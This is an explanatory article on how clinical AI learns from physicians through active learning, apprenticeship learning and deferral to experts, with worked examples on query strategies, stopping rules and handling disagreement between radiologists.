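# How clinical AI learns from physicians and shares decisions with them

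## What a model can learn from a physician

Clinical AI is software that helps physicians and other clinicians diagnose and treat patients. Most of it learns from examples rather than following rules written by its makers. A statistical model can learn to recognise pneumonia on an X-ray from thousands of past cases, but often only a physician can say what those cases show. Researchers study this dependence on physicians in three fields. Active learning is about which cases to ask a physician about. Apprenticeship learning is about how a model can learn a course of treatment from records of what experts did. Learning to defer, or deferral, is about which decisions a working model should leave to a physician.

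A hospital may want a model to read chest X-rays. Its radiologists, the physicians who interpret scans, can write "pneumonia" next to an old image, and that answer is called a label. In intensive care, a physician treats a patient with severe pneumonia for three days, and the hospital records each blood pressure reading and each dose that followed. Such a sequence of situations and actions is called a demonstration. Later, when the model is in use, it estimates the probability of pneumonia in a new patient's X-ray at close to 50%, and a radiologist makes the decision instead.

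A wrong label spoils one training example, and a second reader can often correct it. Poor demonstrations are harder to spot because each dose changes the patient's condition before the physician's next decision, and because the outcome depends on much besides the dose. A wrong decision on a live patient can harm them the same day.

### Labels and predicted probabilities

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. Learning from cases with known answers in this way is called supervised learning. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) described a typical example, a system called CheXNeXt. The researchers started with a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, a mass or fluid around the lung. For each image, a neural network produced a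 number between 0 and 1 for each finding. After every eight images, the training program compared these numbers with the labels and changed the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each network had almost seven million parameters, and the finished system averaged the outputs of ten networks.

Each of the 14 numbers is a predicted probability, the model's estimate of the chance that the finding is present. A clinic usually needs a yes or a no, so someone has to set a threshold. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia, and flags every image that scores above 0.5. If the model flags 80 of the 100, its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, is 80%. If it does not flag 810 of the other 900, its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, is 90%. With the threshold at 0.3, it might flag 92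 of the 100 and leave only 720 of the 900 unflagged, for a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 80%. The choice of threshold depends on whether a missed pneumonia or a false alarm does more harm.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the disease is. At the 0.5 threshold, the imaginary model raises 170 flags, about 80 of them correct. In a population where only 30 people in 1,000 have pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity produce 24 correct flags and 97 false ones.

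Because results shift with the threshold, studies often report the area under the curve (AUC), which covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly drawn image with the disease scores higher than a randomly drawn image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared CheXNeXt with nine radiologists on 420 images, using the majority vote of three other specialists as the reference standard, the answer that counted as correct. There was no significant difference on ten findings. The model did better on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung (AUC 0.862 against 0.808), and the radiologists did better on three findings, most clearly on emphysema (0.911 against 0.704). Neither the model nor the radiologists saw the patient's history, and all the images came from one institution. These conditions differ from ordinary practice, but the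 study does show that a model can do better than physicians on one finding and much worse on another.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model gives 200 images a pneumonia probability of about 0.8 and 160 of them show pneumonia, the match is good. If only 100 do, the probabilities are too high, although the model may still rank sick patients above healthy ones and have a good AUC. This error matters when someone uses the probability itself to find uncertain cases for labelling or to decide when a radiologist should take over. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) traced part of the problem in text classification to rare categories, whose frequency is hard to estimate, and noted that it gets worse when the training set is not a random sample. This is a problem for active learning because it chooses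 its training cases deliberately.

### Treatment as a chain of decisions

A physician can label each X-ray independently, but the dose she gives a patient at ten o'clock affects his condition at a quarter past. Researchers describe treatment problems like this in terms of states, actions, policies and rewards. Low blood pressure during surgery is one example. It can deprive the kidneys of blood, so anaesthetists treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model built to recommend doses of both.

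The state describes the patient at one moment. In this study it was a set of 17 measurements, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and the amounts of fluid and vasopressor given so far, which the team updated for every 15 minutes of surgery. An action is one of the available choices, which here were 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The reward is a number that scores the results. Adiyeke and colleagues gave 15 points if the patient had no acute kidney injury within three days and subtracted 15 otherwise. They also subtracted 1.75 points whenever blood pressure was under 65 mm Hg or 20% below the patient's usual level.

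If the kidney term is counted once, an operation with two low-pressure intervals and healthy kidneys afterwards scores 15 − 2 × 1.75 = 11.5. The same operation followed by kidney injury scores −18.5. On this scale, the 30-point difference makes one kidney injury as bad as about 17 low-pressure intervals, or a little over four hours of low pressure. The research team chose this weighting. When the team tried a different reward, the resulting policy differed more from what the physicians had done.

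*A reinforcement learning algorithm to optimize resource utilization in combat casualty care* also covers fluids, but its algorithm is meant to return a wounded patient's heart rate and blood pressure to a healthy range with as little fluid as possible. Its reward therefore penalizes extra fluid, which the surgical reward does not do directly. The state also differs in that it includes the previous vital signs and the fluid from the last two interventions, presumably because a blood pressure of 95 means something different in a patient who is recovering than in one who is getting worse.

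Both systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the policy that collects the most reward, and in both cases people defined the reward beforehand. An experienced anaesthetist also weighs kidney health against blood pressure, but probably could not put the weights into numbers. A model can still learn from the record of doses she gave in each operation. Apprenticeship learning uses such demonstrations, either by copying the actions or by inferring the reward behind them.

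### Decisions on live patients

A model can be designed to pass some cases to a human, who then decides. Older systems with this option chose which cases to pass using only the model's confidence. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that the choice should also depend on the human's strengths and weaknesses. For example, a model may be bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at it, the model should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor knows a disease well, the model should pass more often than its own confidence would suggest.

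Their evidence came from partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, because real records of human decisions were hard to get. But the CheXNeXt figures suggest that the situation is realistic, since a hospital with that model and those radiologists would have had good reason to treat emphysema and atelectasis differently.

### Why expert time is the scarce resource

Hospitals have plenty of images, and those without labels form what Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, calls the unlabelled pool. The person who answers questions about them is the oracle. Physicians in this role are sometimes wrong, although the word "oracle" suggests otherwise, and they disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. Budd, Robinson and Kainz (2019) point out in *A Survey on Active Learning and Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning* that medical datasets therefore need several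 experts for each annotation, which multiplies the cost.

Labelling images by hand takes a lot of work. For *VinDr-CXR*, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) collected more than 100,000 X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam and had 17 radiologists label 18,000 of them. Three radiologists read each of the 15,000 training images. Three also read each of the 3,000 test images, and two more experienced colleagues then reviewed their readings and settled disagreements. The radiologists in the CheXNeXt study took 240 minutes on average to read 420 images, or about 34 seconds each. At that speed, the 60,000 readings and reviews for *VinDr-CXR* would take roughly 570 hours, and the Vietnamese radiologists also had to draw boxes around the abnormalities.

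Readers answer simpler questions faster. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, readers only sorted X-rays into normal and abnormal. They took 2.3 hours on average for 1,344 images, or about six seconds each.

Much of this work goes into images that teach the model little. Nguyen and colleagues drew their images at random, and 10,606 of the 15,000 training images showed no abnormality. By majority vote, 58 showed a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and one a broken collarbone. Lewis and Gale had described the same difficulty with news stories. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category and the budget allows 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no example of it.

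Labels cost less when software extracts them from the reports that radiologists have already written on nearly every image in the archive. The CheXNeXt training labels came from such software. Rajpurkar and colleagues knew that some were wrong, so they trained a first set of networks, used these to add findings that the labels had missed, and then trained again. Nguyen and colleagues consider errors in extracted labels a serious problem, but the normal-or-abnormal study found 97% agreement between extracted labels and a panel of three radiologists. Both can be right, because telling normal from abnormal is easier than naming and locating 22 kinds of abnormality. Extracted labels may therefore be accurate enough for a coarse question, but finer questions still need labels from a radiologist.

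Radiologists have little time to spare. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, the UK lacks 2,313 full-time radiology consultants, a shortfall of 32% that the College expects to reach 40% by 2030. The College campaigns for more posts, but every radiology department in the country answered its survey. Over five years, the number of complex scans grew by 5.9% a year, while the workforce grew by 3.9%. In the United States, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026), outpatients waited 27% longer for their scans to be interpreted in 2024 than in 2023. AI has not yet brought much relief. Three quarters of UK departments use it, but nearly three quarters of those that use it to help read images told the College that it had no effect on their workload.

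### The working loop

The hospital trains a first model on a small labelled set and applies it to the unlabelled pool. A query strategy, the rule that picks the next cases, selects images for radiologists to label. The team then retrains the model and the cycle repeats. In Lewis and Gale's version, the loop runs "while teacher is willing to label examples", so it is limited by the expert's willingness to continue. For treatment decisions, the team may have no questions to put to physicians, and it fits a policy to their demonstrations instead.

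Someone then has to test the model on cases it was not trained on, using labels more reliable than those used in training. This is why five radiologists labeled each Vietnamese test image, while three labeled each training image. If the model passes, it goes into use, and the hospital divides decisions between it and the physicians. Their decisions produce new records that the model can learn from. Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021), in *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, likewise found people involved at every stage, from preparing data to building, evaluating and refining the model.

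Sharing decisions with radiologists can skew the data a model later learns from. If the model handles easy cases alone, radiologists stop labeling them, and the new data contain mostly hard cases. A radiologist who saw the model's opinion first may also have followed it, making the new label partly the model's own output.

### Where the ideas came from

The parts of the loop were developed in different decades, mostly outside medicine. Active learning took shape in the 1990s. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, defined it by the learner's control over which inputs it gets information about, and argued that in some situations such a learner is provably more powerful than one that doesn't choose its examples. In the same year, Lewis and Gale reported that choosing news titles the classifier was uncertain about could cut the number of labels needed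 by a factor of up to 500. They used a file of existing labels as the "teacher", so their experiment did not include the fatigue or inconsistency of a person labeling examples.

Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, in 1998. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell gave methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also identified its main difficulty, that many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng showed a way around this in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method may never find the expert's true reward, but it produces a policy that scores nearly as well as the expert by that reward. Their example was driving, where people balance many aims they would struggle to write down. Learned deferral came last, in a paper by Madras and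 colleagues at the end of 2017.

*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) describes a shift over this period from reducing human involvement to making the best use of it. For a clinical system, that means deciding when and how much to rely on the physician, which involves different problems in each field. In active learning, developers need a rule for choosing which images a radiologist should read, and they must decide whether one reading is enough. In apprenticeship learning, they must consider whether the expert's choices were right. The model of Adiyeke and colleagues agreed with the physicians on 69% of vasopressor doses, but agreement alone doesn't show who was right about the other 31%. A deferral rule applies to each case while the patient waits, and it requires estimates of how often both the model and the particular physician get such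 cases wrong.

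## Choosing which cases to put to the expert

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 unlabelled chest X-rays and enough radiologist time to read 1,000 of them. It could draw the 1,000 at random or use the active learning loop, which Settles calls pool-based sampling. The team trains the first model on a small seed set, often chosen at random. In each later round, the model makes a prediction for every image left in the pool, the query strategy turns each prediction into a score, and the highest-scoring images go to the radiologists as the next batch. The team then retrains the model with the new labels and repeats these steps until a stopping rule applies.

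*Is Complete Labeling Necessary?* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025), a study of brain scans, started with 100 pairs of image slices out of 5,520 and added 50 pairs in each round.

A model can also decide whether to ask about each scan as it arrives, which takes less computing power but ignores what the other scans look like. Or a program can generate artificial images that are hard to classify. Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues (2025), in *Physician-in-the-Loop Active Learning in Radiology Artificial Intelligence Workflows*, doubt that busy radiologists would have time for synthetic scans. Settles mentions an early handwriting experiment in which many of the generated characters were not recognisable symbols. Most research therefore uses pools. Luo and colleagues knew of few or no commercial radiology products that explicitly involve active learning of any kind.

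### Why a few questions can be enough

Suppose a disease affects everyone whose blood value is above a certain cut-off and nobody below it, and a hospital wants to find the cut-off closely enough to misclassify at most 1% of patients. If it chooses patients at random, it needs on the order of 100 labels, because the cut-off could be anywhere between the highest healthy value and the lowest sick one, and doubling the number of labels only about halves that gap on average.

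Suppose 100 patients are ordered by their blood values and the expert first labels the one in the middle. If she has the disease, the cut-off is no higher than her value, and the 50 patients above her need no label. The expert next labels the patient in the middle of the remaining half. After seven labels, the uncertain range is 100/2⁷, or about 0.8 of a patient, which is under 1% of the group. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* explains that, in general, keeping the error to ε takes about 1/ε random labels but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. A task that needs a million random labels would need about 20 chosen ones.

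This assumes that every answer is right. If the first one is wrong, the search continues in the wrong half, and later answers can't correct the mistake. Experts are also most likely to err near the cut-off, where most of the questions fall.

It also assumes that some cut-off separates the sick from the healthy perfectly. Suppose the best cut-off still misclassifies 10% of patients, and the hospital wants an error rate within one percentage point of that. Dasgupta gives lower bounds for the hardest problems of this type. Leaving out constants, an active learner needs dν²/ε² labels, and a learner given labels for randomly chosen cases needs dν/ε². Here ν is the error of the best rule, ε is the permitted excess, and d measures how flexible the family of possible rules is. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these come to 100d and 1,000d. The tenfold reduction is still useful, but it does not grow as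 the target becomes stricter.

The assumed family of rules can also be wrong. A potassium level, for example, is dangerous when it is either too low or too high. A search for a single cut-off would start with a patient in the middle, move to higher values once the expert judged him healthy, and never reach the patients with low values. When a team doesn't yet know which type of model suits its task, Settles suggests random sampling, at least for pilot studies. Examples selected by one model may not suit another. In experiments with text, decision trees learned well from examples that a different classifier had picked, but various parsers did not learn well from sentences that another parser had picked.

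When positive cases are rare, choosing which cases to label can lose its advantage, even if the expert's answers are perfect and the family of rules is right. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* analyzes rules under which only values between two limits are positive. If a third of patients lie between the limits, a few random questions will find one of them, and repeatedly halving the remaining range then locates both limits quickly. If only one patient in 1,000 does, each negative answer rules out almost nothing, and finding the first positive takes on the order of 1,000 labels. For a rare disease, a keyword search through old radiology reports may be a better start than any query strategy.

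### Uncertain predictions

X-rays don't line up along one axis, so query strategies replace halving with a score. The simplest approach, uncertainty sampling, picks the images for which the model's predicted probabilities are closest to a tie. If ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the most probable and second most probable labels for image x, the three common versions are:

- Least confidence: choose the largest 1 − P(ŷ₁|x).
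- Margin: choose the smallest P(ŷ₁|x) − P(ŷ₂|x).
- Entropy: choose the largest H(x) = −Σ P(y|x) log₂ P(y|x), with the sum running over all labels y.

Suppose the model estimates the probability of pneumonia in three X-rays as 0.95, 0.70 and 0.52. The entropies of these predictions are 0.29, 0.88 and 1.00 bits, so the third X-ray goes to the radiologist first. With only two possible labels, the other two versions rank the X-rays in the same order.

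The three measures can differ when there are more than two labels. For example, a model might give one image probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for pneumonia, fluid and a mass, and another image 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Least confidence ranks the two equally. Margin ranks the first higher because its top two diagnoses are almost level, while entropy ranks the second higher (1.50 bits against 1.07) because none of its diagnoses is unlikely. Settles considers margin and least confidence better suited to reducing classification errors, and entropy to improving the probabilities, but reports that comparisons gave mixed results.

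Uncertainty sampling takes little compute, only one prediction per image, and it can work well. When Settles used it to train a classifier to tell baseball messages from hockey messages, labeling 30 messages gave 81% accuracy, compared with 73% when the 30 were chosen at random.

But entropy depends on the model's own confidence, and a network may classify a brain scan correctly and confidently while relying on an irrelevant part of the image. In *Learning to Select Like Humans*, Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore combined entropy with a measure of how poorly the regions that influenced the model overlapped with those that experts had outlined. After seven rounds and 570 images, accuracy on brain tumours was 77.2%, against 58.0% with random selection. However, the method needs expert outlines, usually the expensive part, for the entire pool before it can choose any images. The reported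 comparison is also only with random selection, so it's unclear how much of the gain entropy alone would have achieved.

### Disagreement between models

A probability near 0.5 can mean that the image itself is ambiguous or that the model has seen too few similar ones. More labels help mainly in the second situation. To tell the two apart, query by committee involves training several models on the same labels and finding images on which they disagree.

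The committee can vote on the label. If V(y) of its C models choose label y, the vote entropy is −Σ (V(y)/C) log₂(V(y)/C). This is 0 when three models agree and 0.92 bits when they split two to one. Committees of two or three models have worked well in practice, according to Settles. But a vote ignores confidence. With two possible labels, two models that give the same label probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 count as disagreeing just as much as two that give it 0.99 and 0.01.

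Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) uses the probabilities instead. It takes the entropy of the committee's average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions:

BALD(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(individual predictions)

Suppose two models both give an X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.5. The average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so BALD, the difference, is 0. For another X-ray, one model gives 0.05 and the other 0.95. The average is again 0.5, but each model's own entropy is only 0.29 bits, so BALD is 0.71. The entropy of the average alone would rank the two images equally. For the first image, both models give the same uncertain prediction, and a label would do little to improve them. For the second, at least one model is badly wrong, and more data could show which. Settles describes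 another measure, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each model's prediction from the committee's average, which gives the same number.

Training several large networks takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout takes less. It runs one network several times with random parts switched off and treats the results as a committee. Ma and colleagues used ten such runs. Budd and colleagues describe one comparison on image classification, including images of diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease), in which separately trained networks gave better results. The dropout versions were too similar to one another, and switching off parts also weakened them.

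A more direct approach is to estimate how much labeling each case would reduce the model's future errors. Settles calls this near-optimal but usually the most computationally demanding strategy, because it requires retraining the model for every candidate case and every possible label. With 10,000 images and two possible labels, choosing one image for the expert would take 20,000 retrainings.

### Coverage, and mixing it with uncertainty

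Core-set selection chooses images to cover the whole pool, regardless of uncertainty. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each image so that similar images end up close together. A common version repeatedly picks the image whose embedding is furthest from that of its nearest labelled neighbour. This avoids labelling ten nearly identical lung images, but it may use labels on images that are unusual but easy.

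Hybrids combine the two aims. Cluster-margin selection groups similar images and then takes images with small margins from different groups. Levy, Assayag and colleagues (2026), in *From Cold Start to Active Learning*, add the two quantities together:

score = α × distance to the nearest selected image + (1 − α) × entropy

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and the default α is 0.3. Suppose image A has an entropy of 0.9 but is almost a copy of an already selected image, at a distance of 0.05. Its score is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.645. Image B, with an entropy of 0.7 and a distance of 0.8, scores 0.73 and is selected first. The program then recalculates the distances, so images similar to B drop down the list.

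### How selection goes wrong

The most obvious problem with selecting cases in batches is near-duplicates. If the model is uncertain about one slice of a brain scan, it is probably uncertain about the neighbouring slices too, so the 50 highest-scoring slices may come from three patients. A team can spot this by counting the patients in each batch, or by noticing that accuracy stays flat as labels are added. The usual remedy is a hybrid method that selects cases for both uncertainty and diversity.

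Uncertainty-based and diversity-based strategies both tend to choose outliers. A blurred X-ray, or one of a knee filed under the wrong code, can have high entropy and is far from everything else in the pool. A sign of this problem is that radiologists reject a rising share of the chosen images as unreadable or irrelevant. Some hybrid strategies reduce it by also favouring images with many similar neighbours. This can also lower the priority of images showing a rare disease, which the model may also treat as outliers.

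Any uncertainty score can miss rare findings. A model that has seen only two collapsed lungs among 500 X-rays may confidently classify the next one as normal, so the score won't select that X-ray for the expert. Such errors hardly change overall accuracy, and a team will notice them only if it tracks the number of labels and the sensitivity for each disease.

Ma and colleagues tested eight strategies for choosing which multiple sclerosis images to have labelled. Their model compared two brain scans of the same patient and marked new lesions, which can be just a few pixels across. The Dice score measures the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, where 1 is a perfect match. With 8% of the first dataset labelled, random selection did best at 0.485, close to the 0.497 that the model reached with all the labels. Core-set selection scored 0.466, BALD 0.458, entropy 0.436 and margin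 0.358. The researchers suspect that margin and least confidence did badly because so few images contained new lesions.

Chance may explain part of this result, since the test set had six patients and the figures average three runs. Each pixel had only two possible labels, so margin and least confidence should select the same slices if the team averaged them over the pixels in the same way. Yet with 4% labelled, they scored 0.264 and 0.347. On a larger dataset from a hospital in Dublin, cluster-margin scored highest, and the scores of all the strategies were closer together. The study supports including random selection in every comparison, but it is weak evidence for ranking the other seven strategies.

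In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to correct for rare classes using a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data. They multiply its probabilities by those of the small model being trained and compute the entropy of the result. Images with low entropy enter the training set with the foundation model's label, and the expert answers questions only about the rest. The method lowers the entropy of images that appear to belong to a rare class, so more of them enter the training set without an expert's label.

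The method was tested on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, using balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. With 10% of the images labelled, it reached 58.1%, compared with 46.9% for random selection and 56.5% for simple confidence-based selection. With 20% labelled, it reached 57.9%, below the 59.6% of BADGE, a hybrid method that selects images likely to change the model strongly and in different ways. The foundation model alone scored 16%, so a hospital should be reluctant to accept its labels for rare diseases.

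The labelled set can also stop resembling the hospital's patients. Dasgupta shows how this can permanently mislead a learner. In the example, patients fall into four groups by the level of a blood value. From lowest to highest, the groups contain 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of patients. The first group is healthy, the second is sick, the third is half healthy and half sick, and the fourth is sick. A small random seed set will probably come only from the two large groups, so the first estimate of the cut-off lies in the middle. The learner then selects only patients near that cut-off, in the third group, for the expert to label. It never gets labels for the second group, which it confidently classifies as healthy, so its error settles at 5%, although a cut-off below the second group would have an error of only 2.5%.

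More labels don't help, because the strategy keeps selecting cases from the same region. A random sample of patients would reveal the error, so the query strategy should never be used to choose the test set. One remedy is to reserve part of each batch for random cases. Another is to keep every cut-off that is still plausible and ask the expert about cases those cut-offs classify differently, which here would include the second group.

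### Choosing the first cases with a pretrained model

All strategies that rely on uncertainty have a cold-start problem. A network trained on eight X-rays estimates probabilities poorly, and using them to choose cases may be worse than choosing at random. Signs of this problem are a learning curve that runs below the random baseline in the first rounds, or one that changes a lot with a different seed set.

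Pretrained models can select the first images to be labeled, known as the seed set, before any labels exist. Levy and colleagues used a network trained on 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images to compute an embedding for every image in the pool. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and clustered them, using the number of clusters that gave the best separation. They put the most central image of each cluster in the seed set. They then divided the remaining places among the clusters in proportion to their size, and filled each cluster's places with the images furthest from those already chosen.

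Suppose the expert can label 20 images from four clusters containing 50, 30, 15 and 5 images. Each cluster gets one label for its central image, and the other 16 labels are split 8, 5, 2 and 1, roughly in proportion to cluster size. The smallest cluster gets two labels in total, or 10% of the labels for 5% of the images. Images of a rare disease get this larger share only if they form their own cluster.

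The researchers tested the method on three small datasets, in each case averaging over several budgets of between 8 and 39 labelled images and over 11 runs. The task was to outline organs or parts of the brain:

| Dataset | Dice, random selection | Dice, cluster-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| CheXmask (lungs and heart, X-ray) | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| Montgomery (lungs, X-ray) | 0.928 | 0.950 |
| SynthStrip (brain structures, MRI) | 0.801 | 0.807 |

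On Montgomery, a measure of the largest gaps between the model's outline and the correct one also fell, from 25.2 to 20.4 mm. A simpler version of the method, with as many clusters as places, scored 0.798 on SynthStrip, slightly worse than random selection, perhaps because some clusters consisted of outliers.

With 12 Montgomery images, cluster-based selection averaged 0.952 and random selection 0.893, but the medians were much closer, at 0.954 and 0.948. Most random draws were almost as good, and one or two of the 11 runs must have scored poorly enough to pull down the average. The main benefit of cluster-based selection here was protection against an unlucky seed set, which is useful to a hospital because it labels its seed set only once.

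The same experiment shows the effect of the cold start. When the team chose eight images by clustering and the next four by entropy, the average was 0.922, lower than when clustering chose all 12. On the other two datasets, where the first model had more images or a different task to learn from, adding images by uncertainty and distance worked slightly better than clustering alone. *SUGFW+* (2026) argues for selecting all the training images at once in any case, because repeated rounds take too much time and computation.

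A good start matters less as the rounds continue. Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi (2026), in *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models*, tested this outside medicine, on detecting objects such as ships and aeroplanes in aerial photographs. They chose the first 50 images either at random or with a foundation model, then used the same query strategy for both. In the first round, the detection score was 37.2 out of 100 with the random start and 43.8 with the foundation model. By the fifth, the scores were 56.4 and 56.9, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Pretrained models are therefore most useful to a team that can obtain only a few dozen labels.

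### When to stop

In principle, labelling should stop when new labels would cost more than the errors they would prevent. But few hospitals could put a price on a missed pneumonia, and Settles finds that money and other outside limits usually end the work before any statistical criterion applies. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that most ecology studies label until a fixed budget runs out, and that few state a stopping criterion. A fixed budget is easy to plan, but labelling may then stop while the model is still improving quickly, or continue long after it has stopped improving.

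A widely used alternative, according to *From Selection to Generation* (2025), is to stop when the improvement on a separate validation set falls below a threshold. This measures what the hospital cares about, but the validation images need labels too. If the model is right on 90% of 200 validation images, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about two percentage points. A rule that stops when the gain drops below one point would then depend largely on chance. Halving the standard error takes 800 validation images, which may be more than the training set contains.

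Other stopping rules need no extra labels. A team can stop when predictions for the pool no longer change between rounds, when the model's uncertainty levels off, or when its error on the training images has fallen to a set fraction of the starting value. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) proposes stopping when the chosen examples no longer add information, and tests the idea on language models. But these rules compare the model only with its own earlier results, so the learner that overlooked the second group of patients would pass easily, with stable predictions and an error stuck at 5%.

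It makes sense for the hospital with 1,000 readings to treat that number as an upper limit and use some of them for a random validation set, which can also show whether the cases selected for training no longer represent the hospital's patients. If 200 readings go to validation, 800 remain for training. But a disease that affects one patient in 100 will appear in only about two of the 200 validation images, too few to tell whether the model can recognise it.

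## Getting reliable answers from fallible experts

Query strategies treat the radiologist's answer as correct. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) lists this as a textbook assumption of active learning, along with the assumption that every case is equally difficult and costly to label. Neither assumption fits clinicians. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues attribute disagreements among even highly experienced clinicians partly to bias and differences in judgement and partly to slips.

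### Hard cases bring more wrong labels

Uncertainty sampling makes the problem worse, because radiologists often disagree on the X-rays a model is uncertain about. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025), the probability of a wrong label therefore rises with the model's uncertainty and falls with the labeller's accuracy. Suppose radiologists mislabel 5% of ordinary X-rays and 25% of borderline ones. In a random batch with 10% borderline images, 7% of the labels will be wrong, compared with 21% if uncertainty sampling selects a batch with 80% borderline images.

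In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested whether the extra errors cancel the benefit of choosing cases. Uy simulated this with three public datasets of measurements from breast tumours, banknotes and a telescope. A simple classifier started with 20 correct labels and collected 100 more, some of which Uy flipped, either at random or more often for hard cases. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the learning curve. On the tumour data, errors concentrated in hard cases reduced this lead by about one point more than random errors did, for most of the error rates tested. The other two datasets did not show this effect, and on average uncertainty sampling never fell behind random selection, even with 30% of labels wrong.

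Uy also compared errors on hard cases with a similar number of random errors among the chosen cases, and found no evidence that the hard-case errors did more harm. This suggests keeping the query strategy and getting better answers for the cases it selects. But the simulated errors were independent, while a group of radiologists can all make the same mistake.

### One reader or a vote

Suppose three radiologists each read 85% of X-rays correctly. All three are right on 0.85³ = 61.4% of the images and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 32.5%, so the majority is right on 93.9%. This holds only if their errors are independent. Suppose instead that 10% of the images contain something that fools everyone, such as a skin fold that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung. Each radiologist can still be right on 85% of all images by being right on 94.4% of the others. The majority is then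 right on only 89.2% of all images, and adding more radiologists could not bring it above 90%.

The third radiologist only needs to read the images on which the first two differ, which is 25.5% of them if errors are independent. This produces the same labels as three readings of every image, but takes an average of 2.26 readings per image. A hospital with 800 readings available for training could label about 355 images this way and expect 22 wrong labels, or label 800 images with one reading each and expect 120 wrong labels.

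### What a discussion finds

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared votes with discussion in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. They studied diabetic retinopathy, which physicians grade from photographs of the retina on a five-step scale. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently. They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they agreed, a procedure called adjudication. The agreed grades became the reference standard.

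By that standard, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The specialists individually caught between 74% and 82% of these, and their majority vote caught 88%. Three general ophthalmologists, who graded the same photographs, caught 75% to 76% individually and 84% by majority. If the graders' errors had been independent, the specialists' vote would have caught about 87% and the general ophthalmologists' about 85%, so voting worked about as well as the formula predicts.

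Even so, the specialists' vote missed 25 of the 210, and in 22 of these the majority had seen no retinopathy. The panel reopened only photographs on which the specialists had disagreed, so at least one of them must have graded each of the 25 differently from the majority. A discussion lets that specialist point out the lesion to the others instead of being outvoted.

A retina specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the panel. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, explained 69 of the differences. Artefacts that looked like disease, such as dust on the lens, explained another 39, and confusion between microaneurysms and small haemorrhages explained 30. The panel found that the official definitions left some cases unclear, and many disagreements ended once its members agreed on more precise definitions. The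 members said they had worked more precisely than physicians do in everyday practice.

An error that all three specialists made would have stayed in the adjudicated reference standard, because the panel never discussed it. Another panel might also grade borderline cases differently.

The choice of standard affected the team's decisions about its model. When the team measured the model's detection of mild or worse disease against the specialists' majority vote, sharper images seemed to help only slightly. When it used the adjudicated grades instead, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. Adjudicating all 1.67 million training photographs was impractical, so the team adjudicated 3,737 others and used them to choose the model's settings. Krause and colleagues credit this small set with a substantial improvement, but the final model also had more training images and a newer design,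 so it's unclear how much the adjudicated grades contributed.

Panels can work remotely. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, four panels using a remote tool produced grades very close to those of the baseline procedure. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.92 and 0.96. Panels with a checklist of features to look for reached consensus in fewer rounds.

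### Abstaining and weighting

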